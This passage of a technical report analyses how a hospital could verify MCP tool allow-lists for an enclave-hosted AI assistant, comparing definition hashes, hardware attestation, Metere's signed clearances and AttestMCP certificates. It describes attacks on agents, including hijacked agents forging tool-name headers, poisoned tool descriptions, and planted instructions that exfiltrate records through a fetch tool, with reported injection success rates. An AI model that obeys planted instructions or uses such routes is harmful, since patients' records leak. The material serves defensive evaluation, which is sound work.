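| A hash of the tool's definition | New code behind the same wording, and another server that copies the definition |
| The server's own measurement | New data, and changes in any service that the measurement doesn't cover |

A bare name is the weakest entry because each server names its own tools. MCP's July 2026 release made lists of names easier to enforce by putting the tool's name in a header of each web request. According to Model Context Protocol, gateways can authorise calls from the header alone. The hospital's gateway shouldn't, because the name also appears in the message body, and a hijacked agent that builds its own requests could put `book_appointment` in the header and `delete_appointment` in the body. The release defines an error for mismatched headers, but the hospital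 would depend on the calendar server to raise it.

An allow-list entry with an address or a key is tied to whoever controls that address or key, which doesn't help when that person is the attacker. The developer of postmark-mcp controlled his package throughout, so an entry with his key would have allowed the version that copied users' emails.

A hash of the definition covers the tool's description and input schema. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies such a hash, a "tool fingerprint", to detect tools that change after approval. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force proposes signed definitions that clients can pin. Either method would catch a hostile instruction added to the calendar's description, but would not have caught the extra line in postmark-mcp, because that line was in the program and could be added without changing the definition.

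The July release also makes definition hashes more stable. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should now return their tools in a fixed order, and the list may no longer vary from one connection to the next. A hostile server can ignore both rules. Servers also tell clients how long they may reuse a stored list, which raises the question of when to check the hash again. The hospital could avoid this by putting the approved text of each definition in the measured configuration and showing the model only that text, so that a changed description never reaches the model.

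Only the server's own measurement reveals new code. Metorial's *attestable mcp server*, a marketplace listing, describes a server from CoBrowser that puts hardware evidence about its code in its TLS certificate. Anyone can build the published source and compare its measurement with the one in the certificate. But if the calendar server loads its tool descriptions from a database, somebody could poison them without changing the measurement, so the hospital's allow-list entry would also need the definition hash.

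### A signed clearance for tool servers

Two proposals from 2026 use "attestation" of a tool server to mean that an authority has signed a statement about the server. Neither requires the server to run in an enclave or to send evidence from its processor.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts from a problem at Metere's company, Enclawed, which wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A typical client offers the model every tool a server advertises, which might include one that deletes all of a user's email.

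In Metere's design, a server publishes a short signed document, the clearance assertion, at a fixed path on its own domain. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, meaning the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The host then goes through six steps:

1. It downloads the document.
2. It checks that the document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
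3. It looks up the signer in its own set of trusted keys, and checks that the key hasn't expired and may vouch for the claimed clearance.
4. It verifies the signature.
5. It checks that the clearance is at least as high as the data requires.
6. If the document lists the addresses where it is valid, the host checks that the server's address is among them.

Enclawed's software includes a healthcare scale that starts at public data and goes up through internal data, protected health information and its more sensitive forms, to embargoed research. If the hospital required the level for protected health information, a calendar server cleared only for internal data would fail at step 5.

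Even when a server passes the checks, the host permits only the tools on a closed list for that server and refuses any other call before sending anything over the network. It records each decision in a hash-linked log, which exposes later changes. In the software's strict mode, the host can't use a server that fails the checks, while the open mode only returns a warning. Metere calls the strict mode "enclaved", but this refers to its rules, not to a hardware enclave.

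The hospital could run this gate inside the assistant's enclave, with the trusted keys and tool lists in the measured configuration. This would also fill a gap in Metere's design, which relies on the host program being untampered with but provides no proof of it.

The clearance is weaker evidence than a measurement because it contains a version number, such as 2.3.1, but no hash of the server's code. The scheduling company could install new software and keep publishing the same document. The document has no expiry date of its own, and Metere leaves revocation of compromised signing keys to future work.

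The document is also public, so an impostor can copy it to another server. Step 6 would catch the copy if the document listed the valid addresses, but that list is optional, and Metere's sample document omits it. Without the list, the copy passes every check. The harm is limited because the host can call only servers in its own registry, so the impostor would also have to get its address added there.

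Metere states that the design doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. It also doesn't detect a server that changes its tool definitions after admission. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, which would use the first definition after admission as the baseline for later checks, even if its description was already poisoned.

Google's servers publish no clearance document, so the software skips the clearance check and relies on a signed extension that contains the server's address and its permitted tools. In this case, which prompted the design, the entry therefore identifies a tool only by name and address.

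### What Metere's tests cover

All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. Of these, 31 used altered names, such as `list_labels; delete_everything`, to try to get past the tool list, and 12 used faulty clearance documents. The work also showed that an earlier version failed to tie a document to the right address.

Metere then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks. The gate rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. These large numbers add little because an exact comparison rejects every name that isn't on the list, and a model can't forge a signature without the private key, as Metere acknowledges. In a live test with Gmail, the gate admitted a permitted tool and blocked an unlisted one.

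The reported tests support the claim that the gate enforces its list, which the hospital would also learn by reading the code. They are not evidence that the listed servers are safe, because no test involved an admitted server that lied or leaked data.

### AttestMCP's capability certificates

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, in which companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would issue certificates to MCP servers. A commercial operator would prove that it controls its domain. An open-source developer would prove control of an account on a package registry such as npm, and the issuer would verify the developer's identity. The account check wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because its developer controlled his npm account, but the identity check might have deterred him.

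The certificate contains the server's identity and the kinds of feature the server may offer, such as "tools", but not the individual tools. Metere's per-server list is more precise on this point. Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP as "TEE-backed", but Maloyan and Namiot's design includes no enclave, measurement or hardware signature.

| | Metere's clearance | AttestMCP certificate | Hardware attestation |
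|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Any key the host trusts for that level | A company that runs a certificate authority | The server's processor |
| What the signature supports | The server may handle data up to this level | This server may offer tools | This code started in an enclave |
| After the operator changes the code | Still valid | Still valid | Different measurement |
| Lifetime | As long as the host accepts the signer's key | A year in the sample certificate | Set by the verifier, down to one connection |

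Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from two benchmarks and wrote the other 137. Attacks succeeded in 26.4 per cent of cases when the agent called tools directly, 52.8 per cent when it used ordinary MCP and 12.4 per cent when it used AttestMCP.

The certificates probably account for little of that improvement. AttestMCP also authenticates each message, labels prompts that come from a server and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers. Maloyan and Namiot don't report testing each part separately. But the success rate of attacks that put instructions in a web page returned by a server fell from 47.8 to 18.4 per cent. A certificate can't stop these attacks when the server is certified, so something else must have helped.

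The figures for attacks that spread from one server to another are also inconsistent:

| Transfers between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed with the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot write that AttestMCP asks for permission by default, and they emphasise that the agent still completes 87.4 per cent of its tasks. But the attack success rate in their final evaluation is 8.7 per cent, which matches the result for the complete ban, so a hospital shouldn't expect to get both figures at once. They assumed that users read each permission request carefully, though they concede that real users may click "Allow" out of habit. They didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

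### Fit with the stateless protocol

Metere's design mostly still works under the July release. The host downloads the clearance document separately from any MCP message and repeats the clearance check at each tool call, so the design doesn't need a session. Any copy of the server can answer, because the document applies to a service rather than one machine. An entry with a hardware measurement is less convenient, because each copy needs its own check.

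Metere gives servers the option of delivering the document in their reply to the opening `initialize` message, but this no longer works because the release removed that message. Servers now have to support a `server/discover` request, and their reply to it could carry the document, but clients don't have to send the request. The Model Context Protocol project lists the proposal as a draft, SEP-2809.

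AttestMCP needs more changes. Maloyan and Namiot analysed the December 2024 specification, in which a server declared its features during the opening handshake. Their certificates confirm those declarations, so the certificates need a new place in the protocol. They could go in the metadata field that each result now has, where servers should identify themselves.

The most successful attack in their tests used sampling, a feature that lets a server send prompts to the client's model, and it succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time. The July release deprecates sampling but keeps it working for at least a year. As clients drop sampling, the attack will stop working and AttestMCP's protection against it will no longer be needed.

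### The reach of a list

Even a perfect way of identifying tools would leave open where the data can go. Write Direct(t) for the destinations to which tool t can send data itself. The tool's reach adds every place to which those destinations can pass the data on:

Reach(t) = Direct(t) ∪ Reach(d) for every d in Direct(t).

The reach of a list L is the union of the reaches of its tools:

Reach(L) = ⋃ Reach(t) for every t in L.

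The union is the right measure because the model can copy text from one tool's results into a call to another. Acharya and Gupta give the example of a file reader and an email tool, each harmless alone, which an attacker can combine to steal a file. The union is an upper limit because rules or labels that block such copying can reduce the actual reach of a particular piece of data.

If the hospital knows nothing about the software at a destination, it has to rely on a contract or treat the reach as unlimited.

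### Two lists that verify equally well

Suppose the provider offers the hospital a choice of two tool allow-lists. The calendar list contains the dose calculator and the scheduling company's calendar server, whose entry includes the server's measurement. The fetch list contains the same calculator and a general tool that can open any web address.

| | Calendar list | Fetch list |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware signature | Valid | Valid |
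| Measurement | Matches the reference value | Matches the reference value |
| Calculator's reach | Nothing outside the enclave | Nothing outside the enclave |
| Other tool's reach | The calendar server, its database, the reminder and log services, and the mobile network | Every server on the internet |
| Effect of adding a tool | New measurement | New measurement |

The hospital can rely on the calendar's short list of destinations only if someone it trusts has checked the code and network rules of all four services. Technical evidence does not cover the mobile network, but the hospital can limit the harm there by requiring that reminders contain only a time.

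An allow-list does nothing to limit where a record can go if it includes a fetch tool that can reach any server on the internet. A planted instruction could use that tool to send the record to any website, just as it could if the assistant had no allow-list.

Adding a well-attested tool to an allow-list doesn't stop data from leaving through another tool on the list. If the provider allowed the calendar alongside the fetch tool, anything the calendar returned could leave through the fetch tool. The calendar's measurement would still protect bookings from the scheduling company's cloud provider, but not from a hijacked assistant.

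There are other reasons to keep the fetch list. The provider can't quietly add an analytics tool that receives every conversation, because the measurement would change. If data leaks, the hospital can rule out calls to unlisted tools and focus on the record of fetched addresses. A shorter list also means that fewer companies receive data in ordinary use.

A short list also limits what a hijacked assistant can do. With the fetch list, it has no tool for cancelling appointments or making payments, though some websites act on a simple request for a page. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 MCP tools in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. Keeping servers off the list also leaves an attacker fewer to exploit. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the agent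 had a single, compromised server, 58.4 per cent when it had two servers, and 78.3 per cent when it had five.

None of these benefits keeps a record secret from somebody who can plant text. If a provider offers the fetch list as evidence of privacy, its attestation doesn't support that claim. The claim would be stronger if the measured configuration also restricted the fetch tool to stored pages from a drug regulator, because the tool's reach would then be small and the hospital could verify it.

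### Tools that users add

A doctor might want a tool that isn't on the list, such as a translation service. In Metere's design, the host can't call a server that has no registry entry, so somebody has to change the configuration first. If the configuration is measured, the hospital then sees a new measurement.

Many providers will prefer to let users add tools while the assistant is running. The measurement then covers the program that accepts new tools but not the tools themselves. Unless that program restricts which tools it accepts, the list can grow to include any tool, even if it contains only a calculator when the hospital checks it.

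When a server has no certificate, AttestMCP can accept it with a warning, ask the user, or refuse it. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay with warnings if most servers remain unsigned. Of the 127 installation guides for MCP servers they examined, 73 per cent instructed users to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity. AttestMCP records which servers have presented certificates, but this can't help a doctor who follows such a guide and installs a hostile server on first contact.

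A signed catalogue would be a reasonable compromise. The hospital would review and sign a set of tools, and the measured code would let doctors add tools only from that set. The attestation would then prove who can approve a tool but not which tools are active, so the hospital should calculate the reach of the whole catalogue. The enclave should also limit each added tool to the session of the doctor who added it.

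The allow-list protects the hospital against unannounced tool additions only if the hospital compares each new list with the old one, instead of accepting any list the AI provider signs.

Reviewing every change by hand may be too much work, since the scheduling company's services alone could produce 208 new measurements a year. The hospital could accept routine code updates automatically and require a person's approval when a change adds a tool or a destination. This works only where attested network rules confine the tool, because otherwise a code update can give it new destinations. When the provider changes the list, the assistant should close existing connections, so that the hospital's software must verify the new list before it sends another record.

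### Questions to ask about a list

The hospital should first ask where each tool on the list can send data. If even one can reach the whole internet, the measured configuration doesn't prove that the records the model reads stay confidential, unless other measured rules keep the data from getting to that tool.

1. Where can each tool send data, including through the services behind it?
2. Which of those limits does measured code enforce, and which depend on a contract?
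3. Can the model copy one tool's results into a call to another?
4. Does the measurement include the list itself, or only a program that loads a list later?
5. Does the code refuse every unlisted tool, and can the agent reach the network without calling a tool?
6. What could each tool's provider change without changing the entry?
7. If a tool server is "attested", did its processor sign a measurement, or did a company sign a statement? What did that company check?
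8. Who can add a tool, and does the hospital's software see new evidence before it sends the next record?
9. Which older lists does the hospital's software still accept?
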